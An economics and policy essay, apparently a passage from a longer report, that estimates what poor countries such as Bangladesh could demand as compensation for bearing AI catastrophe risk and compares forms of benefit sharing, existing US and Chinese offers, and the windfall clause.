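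Bangladesh, whose foreign minister asked at the United Nations who bears AI's risks, has about 175 million people. According to the World Bank, its income per person in 2024 was about $2,800 at market exchange rates and roughly $10,000 after adjusting for its lower prices, compared with about $86,000 in the United States. Robinson and colleagues use the price-adjusted figure because it reflects what people can buy. The results below use market rates because a developer would pay in ordinary dollars. For comparison, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculated an average value of $420,000 for lower-middle-income countries, the World Bank category that includes Bangladesh.

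| Method | Value of a statistical life | 1% risk, per person | 1% risk, all of Bangladesh | In years of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1.5 | $153,000 | $1,530 | $270 billion | 0.55 |
| 100 times income | $280,000 | $2,800 | $490 billion | 1.0 |
| Viscusi and Masterman's average | $420,000 | $4,200 | $740 billion | 1.5 |
| 160 times income | $448,000 | $4,480 | $780 billion | 1.6 |

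For small risks, the price in years of national income is roughly the chance of death multiplied by the ratio of the value of a statistical life to annual income. If that ratio is 100, a 1% risk costs one year's income, and the superforecasters' 0.38% risk costs a little under five months' income.

These sums are much larger than the $14 that a person living on $1,000 a year wanted for a 1% risk in the earlier example, because that example counted only one year of life. An adult has several decades to lose, and $14 for each of 40 years comes to $560. As a share of income, that is close to the lowest estimate in the table.

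The bill could be higher still. The multiple of 100 comes from surveys of what people would pay for safety, but the bill depends on what they would accept to give it up. Robinson and colleagues left out surveys of what people would accept because they considered them less reliable. If the sevenfold gap that Horowitz and McConnell found between the two amounts applied in full, the middle estimate would rise from $490 billion to about $3.4 trillion, which is probably too high. The American values behind the other three estimates in the table already measure acceptance, since they come mainly from the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs. But the people of Bangladesh would not be choosing the AI risk in the way that workers choose those jobs.

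Exchange rates are another source of error. A dollar buys more than three times as much in Bangladesh as in the United States, but only if people spend it on local goods. Medicines and computer chips cost about the same everywhere, and a payment as large as a year's national income would push up local prices. A government that planned to spend the money on imports would need a larger sum to leave its people no worse off.

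### The bill for every country outside the United States and China

*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a statistical life in the member states of the World Health Organization. It starts from an American value of $13.4 million, which is 156 times income per person, and assumes an income elasticity of 1. The average for 7.99 billion people is $3.76 million at purchasing power parity, so a 1% risk to all of them would cost about $300 trillion. Excluding the United States and China leaves just under $200 trillion, or about $100 trillion at market exchange rates.

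At 100 times income, the total would be about $63 trillion, which is what all the other countries together earn in a year. The United States and China together earn about $48 trillion a year. Even using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the total would be between $24 trillion and $38 trillion.

The total is a useful estimate of the external cost, even though no developer is likely to pay it and none needs the consent of every country. If taking the extra risk brings the world less than this in benefits, it is inefficient in Coase's sense, regardless of who pays or whether anyone does.

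### When no payment is large enough

The right price for a 10% risk is more than ten times the price for a 1% risk, because only survivors can enjoy a payment and each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models both effects.

Suppose AI carries a one-off chance p of killing everyone straight away. If it does not, people consume c1 every year instead of c0. Let u(c) now stand for how good a year of life is at consumption c, with death still at zero. The condition for accepting the risk is then the one from the $1,000-a-year example:

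(1 − p) × u(c1) = u(c0)

Jones sets today's American consumption at 1 and values a year of life at about six years' consumption. This figure comes from valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and dividing by average consumption of about $40,000. The model also includes risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 2, a year of life at consumption c is worth u(c) = 7 − 1/c. That is 6 units at today's consumption and 6.5 at double that, and further growth can't raise it above 7.

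Solving for the new level of consumption gives c1 = 1 / (7 − 6/(1 − p)). When p is 10%, 6/0.9 is about 6.67, so the denominator is about a third and consumption has to triple. When p is 1 in 7, the denominator is zero and no finite amount is enough. The table gives the permanent rise in consumption needed for different risks, and compares risk aversion of 2 with 1 and 3.

| One-off risk of extinction | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
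|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 7% | 57% | 82% | 221% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | No amount |
| 15% | 188% | No amount | No amount |

The choice of risk aversion hardly matters for a 1% risk, but it determines whether a 10% risk has a price at all. With risk aversion of 1 (log utility), u(c) = 6 + log c, as the $1,000-a-year example assumed. Every risk short of certain death then has a price, though for a 50% risk the price is about 400 times today's consumption. With risk aversion of 3, u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and no price exists for a risk of 1 in 13 (about 7.7%) or more.

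Under log utility, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI promised unlimited consumption. Few people would accept that implication. Jones finds it unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes risk aversion above 1. An adviser should therefore expect a limit to the extinction risk people would accept, but its exact level is uncertain. In general, the limit is 1/(1 + (r − 1) × v), where r is risk aversion and v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Replacing the $40,000 consumption figure with the $56,000 in Jones's later paper lowers v to about 4.5 and raises the limit at risk aversion 2 from 14% to 18%.

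Growth that would happen without AI lowers the risk people would accept, because a catastrophe would destroy that growth too. In a fuller version of the model, American consumption grows at 2% a year without AI. At risk aversion 2, the highest risk people would accept for unlimited consumption then falls from 14% to 7.1%. At risk aversion 3, it falls to 2.6%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added growth without AI to a simpler version, in which people choose how long to run a risky AI. In the case that changed most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15.

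The American numbers can't simply be applied to a poor country. Below a seventh of American consumption, 7 − 1/c is negative, which implies that life is worse than death. A seventh of $56,000 is $8,000. Average income in Bangladesh is only a little above that after adjusting for prices, and people there save part of it, so the formula implies that the average Bangladeshi would be better off dead. The results are hardly more sensible just above that level. The formula implies that people with a fifth of American consumption would accept up to a 71% chance of death for a large enough payment.

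The fix is to set the country's consumption at 1 and use its own value of a year of life. An average adult in Bangladesh has about 40 years left, so if a statistical life is worth 100 times annual income, a year of life is worth about 2.5 times annual income. The next table uses income in place of consumption and keeps risk aversion at 2.

| Value of a statistical life | Rise needed for 1% risk | For 5% risk | For 10% risk | Limit |
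|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 times income (elasticity of 1.5) | 1.4% | 8% | 18% | 42% |
| 100 times income | 2.6% | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 160 times income | 4.2% | 27% | 80% | 20% |

At the middle value, Bangladesh would need about $13 billion a year to accept a 1% risk, $74 billion for a 5% risk and $188 billion for a 10% risk. A tenfold rise in the risk raises the price about fifteenfold. The payments would have to continue permanently and grow with the economy.

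The limits in the table are too high for a country that is growing quickly, because it has more to lose than its present income suggests. If income per person in Bangladesh would grow at 4% a year without AI, and we keep the rest of Jones's assumptions, the limit at the middle value falls from 29% to about 10%.

### Why consent costs less where people are poorer

Viscusi and Masterman put the value of a statistical life at $45,000 in the country where it is lowest and $18.3 million where it is highest, about 400 times as much. At those values, a person's consent to a 1% risk of death costs $450 in the first country and $183,000 in the second. Many people find this offensive because it seems to count the lives of the poor for less. A developer could also use such numbers to argue that a poor country has no right to ask for more.

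Economists reply that the figures describe what people can afford to give up, and that ignoring this would hurt the poor. An average American would pay almost $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. In Malawi, where average income in 2015 was $1,120 even after adjusting for prices, that would be most of a year's income. Robinson and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to expect the same values from people with such different incomes. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) objects for the same reason to applying the low elasticities that American agencies use to much poorer populations. A government in Malawi that used American values would spend money on reducing tiny risks when its people would rather spend it on food.

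That is a good defence when a country is spending its own money. It is weaker when a rich foreign company creates the risk, because the company's payments to Malawians aren't limited by what Malawians could pay for safety themselves. The lower price is still a fair estimate of what would leave people in a poor country no worse off, since $2,800 doubles an average Bangladeshi's income for a year and makes little difference to an average American. But the bill is best treated as a minimum, because Nozick's complaint about how compensation divides the gains applies here.

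A country could reasonably ask for more than the floor. The OECD recommends different values for different countries by default, but says a single value may be more appropriate when countries decide on a common policy with one vote each. It also says analysts could consider a single value for air pollution and climate change, and AI risk crosses borders in the same way. At the OECD's global value of $2.7 million, a 1% risk to Bangladesh would cost about $4.7 trillion, almost ten times the middle estimate.

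Another approach keeps the different values but gives more weight to money that goes to poorer people. The Center for Health Decision Science's *New OECD Research on “Valuing Life”* calls for this weighting, and Pega and colleagues say analysts must also show how benefits and costs fall on different groups. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, weighting each dollar by the inverse of income counts every life equally.

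If a fund that compensates the whole world paid each country according to its own valuation of the risk, well over half of the money would go to rich countries such as Japan and Germany. A developer can't save money by moving the risk of extinction to a poorer country, as it could with nuclear waste, but low valuations in poor countries would still leave them with a small share of the compensation.

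### Reasons for a poor country to accept more risk

If AI raises incomes, poorer people have more to gain from it. Jones points out that people with low consumption would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. The best policy is to run it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With risk aversion of 2, Americans would stop after 4.5 years, having taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be five, and Americans would never start, because a year of their lives is already worth six years' consumption.

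By the same rule, a Bangladeshi whose year of life is worth 2.5 years' income would choose to run the AI for about 11 years at a yearly risk of 1%, and for about 5 years even at 2%. Bangladesh's government could therefore reasonably want faster AI progress than a careful US government would. The calculation assumes that incomes grow by 10% a year in Bangladesh, not just in California. If most of the growth stays with the developer, Bangladesh would share the risk but get little of the benefit.

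Better health is an even stronger reason to accept the risk than higher consumption. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk. In the fuller model, with growth of 10% and risk aversion of 2, people accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, they accept up to 29%. Halving the death rate means doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, far more than a country could expect from an offer of medical software. But if AI added only two years to the 40 that an average adult has left, that alone would make up for a one-off risk of nearly 5%.

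Delay therefore loses lives as well as money. Suppose six people in every thousand die each year, and AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay would then mean the avoidable deaths of 0.06% of the population. If a year of extra safety work cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 0.1% of the population in expectation, so the delay would be worthwhile. If it cut the chance only to 0.95%, the delay would lose more lives than it saved, counting only people now alive. *‘The AI Dilemma’* modelled a six-month pause and counted delayed growth as the cost. The pause improved welfare in a minority of cases, mainly when extra consumption kept more of its value as people got richer.

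Only the benefits that depend on taking the extra risk reduce the country's compensation. A developer will want to deduct all these benefits, but many would reach the country through ordinary trade without any agreement, and some would also come from slower and safer development a few years later.

Suppose that AI permanently adds 4% to Bangladesh's income, the share the International Monetary Fund thinks possible for sub-Saharan Africa, and that safer development would delay this gain by three years. Accepting an extra 1% risk would then bring Bangladesh three more years of the gain, worth about $59 billion before accounting for growth and discounting. Subtracting this from the $490 billion bill for the risk leaves roughly $430 billion. A developer could claim it owed nothing because the full gain over 40 years is worth about $780 billion, but Bangladesh would get most of that gain without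 the extra risk.

The adviser should then compare that remainder with what the offer adds to ordinary trade, such as a discount on AI models. The developer may deduct the benefits of trade from the bill or include them in the offer, but not both.

If development will go ahead whatever the country decides, the country faces the same risk and receives the same gains from trade whether or not it signs. By signing, it gives up only some rights and influence. The bill still measures the harm, but how much of it anyone will pay depends on the country's bargaining power.

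### What the estimates leave out

The figures so far exclude future generations. Jones also leaves them out of the main calculation, but then adds one future generation as large as the present one and counts each newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of an average adult. That triples what is at stake. On the same assumption, the middle estimate for Bangladesh would rise from $490 billion to about $1.5 trillion, and the extra trillion would be what people alive today ask for on behalf of their descendants.

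Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model, depending on whether AI also extends lives. With a risk aversion of 2, if AI brings unlimited consumption but no better health, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives. Few people would want to risk humanity's survival on that result, which is a reason not to rely on the model alone for decisions about the distant future.

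A government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should ask the same price as if it were certain of 5%, because the price depends on the mean of the possible probabilities rather than the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Anyone who trusted that mean would conclude that no sum could compensate Americans, since it exceeds their limit of 1 in 7 at risk aversion 2. However, a few very worried respondents can raise a mean a great deal, so an adviser should not settle the question on this figure alone.

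The adviser also has to turn the chance of a catastrophe into each person's chance of death. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If such an event has a 10% chance, each person's risk of death is 1% if it kills a tenth of humanity and 10% if it kills everyone. The first table gives the price for a 1% risk, and the price for a 10% risk is about fifteen times as high.

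Jones's model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a population can recover from individual deaths by having children, but cannot recover from extinction. They suggest that humanity may therefore be less willing to accept a shared risk than an individual one.

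A 1% annual risk also accumulates, reaching 9.6% after ten years and passing the American limit of 1 in 7 during the sixteenth year. A country that based its price on a single year of 1% risk and then signed an agreement with no end date would be accepting far more risk than it was paid for.

Growiec and Prettner study risks that arrive late or keep growing. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, risk aversion is 1.5, and people discount the future at 3% a year. Society should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain to come eventually, society should accept it only if it is at least 196 years away. The two limits are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, well-being 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as well-being today. If the risk keeps rising as the economy grows, society should never accept it. They calculate that,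 even with log utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a one-off 10% risk.

The 0.28% limit is far stricter than the 4.9% in Jones's fuller model, even though Jones's model assumes more risk aversion and slower growth. Most of the difference comes from how Growiec and Prettner measure the value of life. In their model, life at bare subsistence is worth nothing, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. At risk aversion 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in American data. Changing the 430 to six while keeping their other assumptions raises the acceptable one-off risk from 0.28% to about 16%. An adviser should therefore not quote 0.28% in a negotiation as the most risk that people would accept.

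Their result about growing risk is more useful. If each new generation of AI is more dangerous than the last, a price based on this year's risk will soon be too low. A country should therefore sell its acceptance for a fixed period and up to a stated level of risk, and recalculate the price before agreeing to anything beyond that.

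## Choosing the form of payment

By the middle estimate, Bangladesh would need about $13 billion a year to be no worse off for bearing a 1% risk of extinction. That figure assumes cash, which foreign governments and companies rarely offer. They mostly offer chips, software and training, so an adviser has to work out what these are worth to the country's own people before comparing them with the $13 billion.

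*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides benefit sharing into three forms: sharing access to finished AI systems, the money those systems earn, or the resources used to make AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) adds a say in decisions about AI and help with national security.

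Justen also separates benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, while power sharing gives the recipient capabilities or control that change it. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large enough gift of money that the giver can't take back also gives the recipient power. Justen thinks the United States may have to share power to get another state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. A country without such a programme has less to trade and should expect to be offered benefits rather than power.

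### Five tests for an offer

An adviser can ask five questions about any offer. What is it worth to the people who receive it? Would they have received it anyway? Can the giver take it back? Does it raise the risk it is meant to compensate for? Does it reach the people exposed to that risk, or only a ministry and a few firms?

Three of these questions match problems that Dennis and colleagues raise. Benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, it may increase the risk, and a powerful state may use it to coerce a weaker one. They also list two problems that could prevent a good offer from being made. Sharing may require more than governments and companies are willing to give, and rivalry may lead states to withhold whatever is most valuable.

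The first question is easy to get wrong because a gift's list price can be far above its value to the recipient. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. If a developer gave one to each of Bangladesh's 175 million people, it could claim to be giving $42 billion a year, more than three times the bill. But few people who live on $2,800 a year would spend $240 of it on a chatbot. Suppose half the population could get online and would pay $20 a year for what the subscription adds to the free version. The gift would then be worth $1.75 billion a year to Bangladesh, about 4% of its list price and less than a seventh of the bill.

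Computing power is more flexible than a subscription, since a country can use it to train models, adapt existing ones or run applications. But chips need electricity, cooling and engineers, and the engineers can move abroad. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. If a training programme lost graduates at that rate, it would mostly help the countries that hired them.

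Sharing chips could also add to the danger. Dennis and colleagues worry that hostile groups might use them, and that more competitors at the frontier would put developers under more pressure to skip safety tests. A poor country with a few thousand chips would add little to that competition, but hostile groups could still use its chips, because it may not be able to check who rents them.

By giving a country a data centre to host, the giver may begin to share power, in Justen's terms, without intending to. If a developer comes to depend on computing in that country, the country can hinder the developer and use that ability to bargain next time.

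Access to a model on the developer's own servers gives the recipient no such hold. According to Justen, the giver can provide a model one to three generations behind its best, filter the answers, monitor the users, slow the model down, or cut it off at any time. In June 2026, a US order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and one analysis in Just Security called the order's breadth "unprecedented". Just Security also reports that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because US export policy has become less rules-based.

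Downloadable models avoid this problem, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have copied. But that also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people make a pathogen. As models become more dangerous, it gets harder to find a form of access that is both secure for the recipient and safe for everyone else.

Money avoids that dilemma. Once a developer has paid, it can't easily get the money back, and a hospital built with it doesn't make AI more dangerous. Recipients can also spend the money on AI, which is why Dennis and colleagues think they may value it more than goods of the same price. The main difficulty is choosing who receives it. A government may waste or steal the money, but a foreign company that pays citizens directly is deciding how to distribute wealth in someone else's country. A donor might also count aid it was already giving as part of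 the payment. Only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so recipients have reason to be suspicious of new promises.

Unlike most forms of payment, decision rights can reduce the risk itself. Justen suggests regular briefings on American AI development, a chance to add tests that models must go through, places for foreign scientists in safety research, and a say in whether and how to use advanced systems. If a country's influence led a developer to cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, that would be worth about $49 billion to Bangladesh, a tenth of its bill, and about $6 trillion to all the countries outside the United States and China. Briefings alone are unlikely to achieve this. A country should value a seat by the decisions it could change, which may be none if the seat has no vote.

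The value of security help varies even more from country to country. American military protection is worth a great deal to Taiwan and much less to Malawi, and it ties the recipient to one side of a rivalry. Better detection of new diseases and defences against cyberattacks would be useful almost anywhere. They would reduce the harm from people who use AI as a weapon, but would do less against an AI system that had escaped human control.

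The table assesses each form of payment for a poor country. It lists electricity and internet connections separately, because nearly every other form depends on them.

| Form | Worth to the recipient | Would it come anyway? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Effect on the risk | Does it reach those exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | High only with electricity and engineers | Partly, at market prices | Cloud credits yes, delivered chips hardly | May raise it | Few people directly |
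| Training | Moderate, less if graduates emigrate | Partly | Not once people have learned | Small | Slowly |
| Access on the developer's servers | Well below list price | Mostly | Yes, at once | Some misuse, but the developer can monitor it | Only people online |
| Downloadable models | Moderate | Mostly | No | Raises it if the model is dangerous | Only people online |
| Electricity and internet | High | Partly, and slowly | Not once built | Very small | Yes, if rural areas are included |
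| Money | Full value | No, unless it is relabelled aid | Only future instalments | Small | Depends on the government |
| Decision rights | Depends on what the country can change | No | Yes, by ignoring them | Can lower it | Everyone, if the risk falls |
| Security help | High for some countries, low for others | Allies may already have it | Promises yes, equipment hardly | Defences lower the harm | Mostly |

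For most poor countries, money and electricity are the best payments, and decision rights are the best addition to ask for. Access to AI models is the worst payment, although it costs developers the least.

### Whether markets will spread the benefits anyway

Ordinary trade may well bring much of AI to poorer countries without any deal. In January 2025, people could use ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, and prices for leading models were falling quickly. Dennis and colleagues point out that software spreads more easily than physical technology, and that most people can benefit from an AI system without building one.

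Competition from China has strengthened this case. According to Lawfare, in late 2024 Chinese models that anyone can download had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models there. If an American company charges too much or its government cuts off access, a customer can switch to a model that is nearly as good. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so its usage is weak evidence of what farmers or nurses in poor countries use.

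Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are much less optimistic about markets. They argue that companies invest little in poorer countries because they see them as unprofitable and legally risky. Governments also treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict what companies may share. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds that poorer countries often have to rely on systems trained on Western data, which are poorly suited to their conditions. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else.

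The two sides are partly talking about different things. Markets are spreading the use of AI models quickly, and will probably continue to, but they are not spreading computing power or profits in the same way. A cheap model is also no use to a village without electricity. An adviser should therefore place very little value on an offer of model access, and more on cash, power lines and skills that the market would not have provided.

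The comparison should start from what the country had before the developer state imposed any restrictions. Dennis and colleagues describe how a state could block trade in a technology that would have spread by itself, and then offer to lift the block in exchange for concessions, so the recipient would give something up to get back what it already had.

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. If the United States later offered Malaysia an exemption as part of a deal on AI risk, Malaysia should value it at close to zero.

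### What developing countries ask for and what they can use

At the UN meetings in September 2026, developing countries asked above all for a greater say in how the world governs AI, according to Dunya News. As part of that demand, Bangladesh asked who bears the risk and who answers for harm. The countries' complaint is well founded. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Only the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined them all.

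The other demand was for equal access to AI, which speakers called for at China's main AI conference in July 2026. That month ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argued that binding rules on extreme risks won't win broad support unless access is part of the bargain. It wants countries to have shared regional computing, help adapting open models, and full freedom to set their own rules on everything except extreme risks.

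At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, with money from governments, companies and charities. That would be about $40 for each person on the continent.

These demands fit the five tests only in part. A greater say is the form of payment most likely to reduce the risk. Access is worth less, because many people could not use it:

- About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet. In sub-Saharan Africa 37% were online in 2023, and one study there put the figure at 12% in rural areas.
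- Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity.
- At early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia.
- Women in sub-Saharan Africa were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet, so free access would go disproportionately to men.

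Prices have fallen since then, but power lines and schools take years to build. ICT4Peace notes that shortages of energy, connections, computing, data, skills and public money make one another worse. A government that can't afford a reliable grid can't run a data centre. Its engineers emigrate if they can't find work locally.

It would therefore make sense for a country like Malawi to ask for electricity and internet connections first. Dennis and colleagues recommend digital infrastructure as something rich countries could fund immediately, because it carries little risk and would help even if AI proves less useful than expected. The infrastructure would also be hard to take back, whereas a developer state that stopped cooperating could switch off a model.

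### The offers made so far

The largest government programme is the American AI Exports Program, which the US Commerce Department now calls the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion in March. Groups of companies then submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November, the department chose a first batch of 33 groups.

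Each group sells a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for single deals without offering a complete package.

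The programme benefits American sellers first, and buyers still have to pay. The International Trade Administration says the aim is AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Financing could help poorer buyers, but there has been little of it in the past. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit bank approved less than $8 million for purchases of American AI. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar, one of the world's richest countries. Even Qatar is only getting permission to buy chips and isn't being paid to bear a risk.

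Some of these sales would have happened without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the government not to use it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that public money go only to strategically important exports that the market would not have delivered. An adviser abroad can apply the same test by asking an American negotiator what the country would get that it couldn't already buy.

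American chips also come with conditions, but these concern China. Under the November rule, data centres abroad need a licence if they rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. In the five countries that now need licences, American-owned companies are exempt if they report on their chips, but a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor needs a licence. The exemption encourages American ownership, which leaves the host country with less control over the computing on its soil.

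OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, is a commercial offer backed by the American government. OpenAI proposed to help countries build data centres, provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs, and set up funds for local start-ups. It aimed for ten projects in the first phase. An early project was a one-gigawatt data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, which would use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

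In return, OpenAI asked partner countries to invest in Stargate, its programme for building the computing infrastructure it needs. This makes the offer a poor form of compensation. A partner would help pay for faster development of frontier AI, which would add to the risk it already bears. The partner would also have a financial reason to oppose any slowdown. OpenAI promised to keep improving its safety and security controls, but did not offer partners a vote on what it builds.

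China presents its offer as cooperation among developing countries. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China made "shared benefits" a main principle and promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and said that China would share its experience and products with developing countries. The proposal included no sum of money or guaranteed amount of computing.

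China's initiative mentions safety, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American export controls. China would probably expect countries that joined to support it on that point. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare benefit sharing to foreign aid as a way for countries to compete for influence, and warn that poorer countries will face pressure to choose a side.

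The published terms of these American and Chinese offers do not require a recipient to keep quiet about catastrophic risk, but dependence on a supplier could have the same effect. If a country's hospitals and tax offices ran on one company's models, its government would think carefully before asking the General Assembly to seek a legal opinion on the dangers of that company's work, because the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the G7's network of think tanks, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding rights to it. A country can also protect itself by using more than one supplier and keeping a downloaded model ready.

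Researchers outside the developer governments have proposed arrangements that make safety an explicit condition. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The measures against spread deal with who gets dangerous AI. A recipient could comply fully and still face the same risk from the companies that build it, so an exposed country would also need to ask for limits on the developers.

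The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) turned some of these ideas into proposals for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. One was a shared public infrastructure for AI, with open models, data in many languages and computing credits, which could use Indian supercomputers as its first hub. Another was a review, led by developing countries, of the harms and benefits AI has actually brought them. Both would make recipients less dependent on a single developer state, and the review would help them judge future offers. Both are still proposals and have no budget of their own.

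The UN's plans would provide money, which does well on the tests, but the amounts are small. In The Strategist's *Unlocking AI’s potential for all through global collaboration*, the leaders of the UN's advisory body on AI described its seven recommendations, which included a global fund and a network for building skills. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to provide developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests setting up such funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, modeled on the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries.

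It would be harder for one government to threaten to cut off a UN fund than to cut off access to its own companies' models, and the fund could pay for electricity and training as well as AI. But contributions would be voluntary. $3 billion divided among everyone outside the United States and China is less than 50 cents each, while compensating them for a 1% risk of catastrophe would take about $63 trillion, or nearly $10,000 each. Of the forms of payment under discussion, only a share of AI companies' future profits could conceivably produce that much money.

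## Testing whether a windfall pledge could cover the bill

A windfall clause is a company's advance commitment to give away a set share of any profits above a very high threshold. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should develop superintelligent AI only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom suggested that a company could adopt this "common good principle" cheaply by keeping its ordinary profits and sharing only the excess over some huge sum, such as a trillion dollars a year.

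O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this suggestion into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. They mainly wanted to soften job losses and inequality, and did not design the clause as payment for the risk of catastrophe. An earlier, shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), comes a little closer to such a payment, since it would direct money particularly towards reducing the harms of the AI that produced the windfall.

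### How the clause would work

What a company owes each year depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The rates rise in bands, as income tax rates do. World output is about $111 trillion on the figures used earlier for the bill, which gives these thresholds:

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
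| Up to 0.1% | Up to $111 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $111 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11.1 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $11.1 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest, giving away about a tenth of its profits in total. O'Keefe and colleagues call these rates illustrative. They set the 1% rate at roughly what large American companies already give to charity, so that a company would get used to paying before the sums became large. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to pay the 1% rate, and they found no company in history that had earned enough to pay the 20% rate.

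They leave open who would receive the money. The company would sign its contract with a "distributor", a body that passes the money on. They ask whether the distributor should give equal shares to each state, equal shares to each person, or more to poorer countries.

A company has the most reason to sign before it is rich, because the pledge costs little then. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards (in 2010 dollars). If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance, they put the cost of the pledge at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might attract idealistic staff and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. Its directors could also defend the pledge to shareholders, because American courts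 should judge the decision by the pledge's expected cost at signing.

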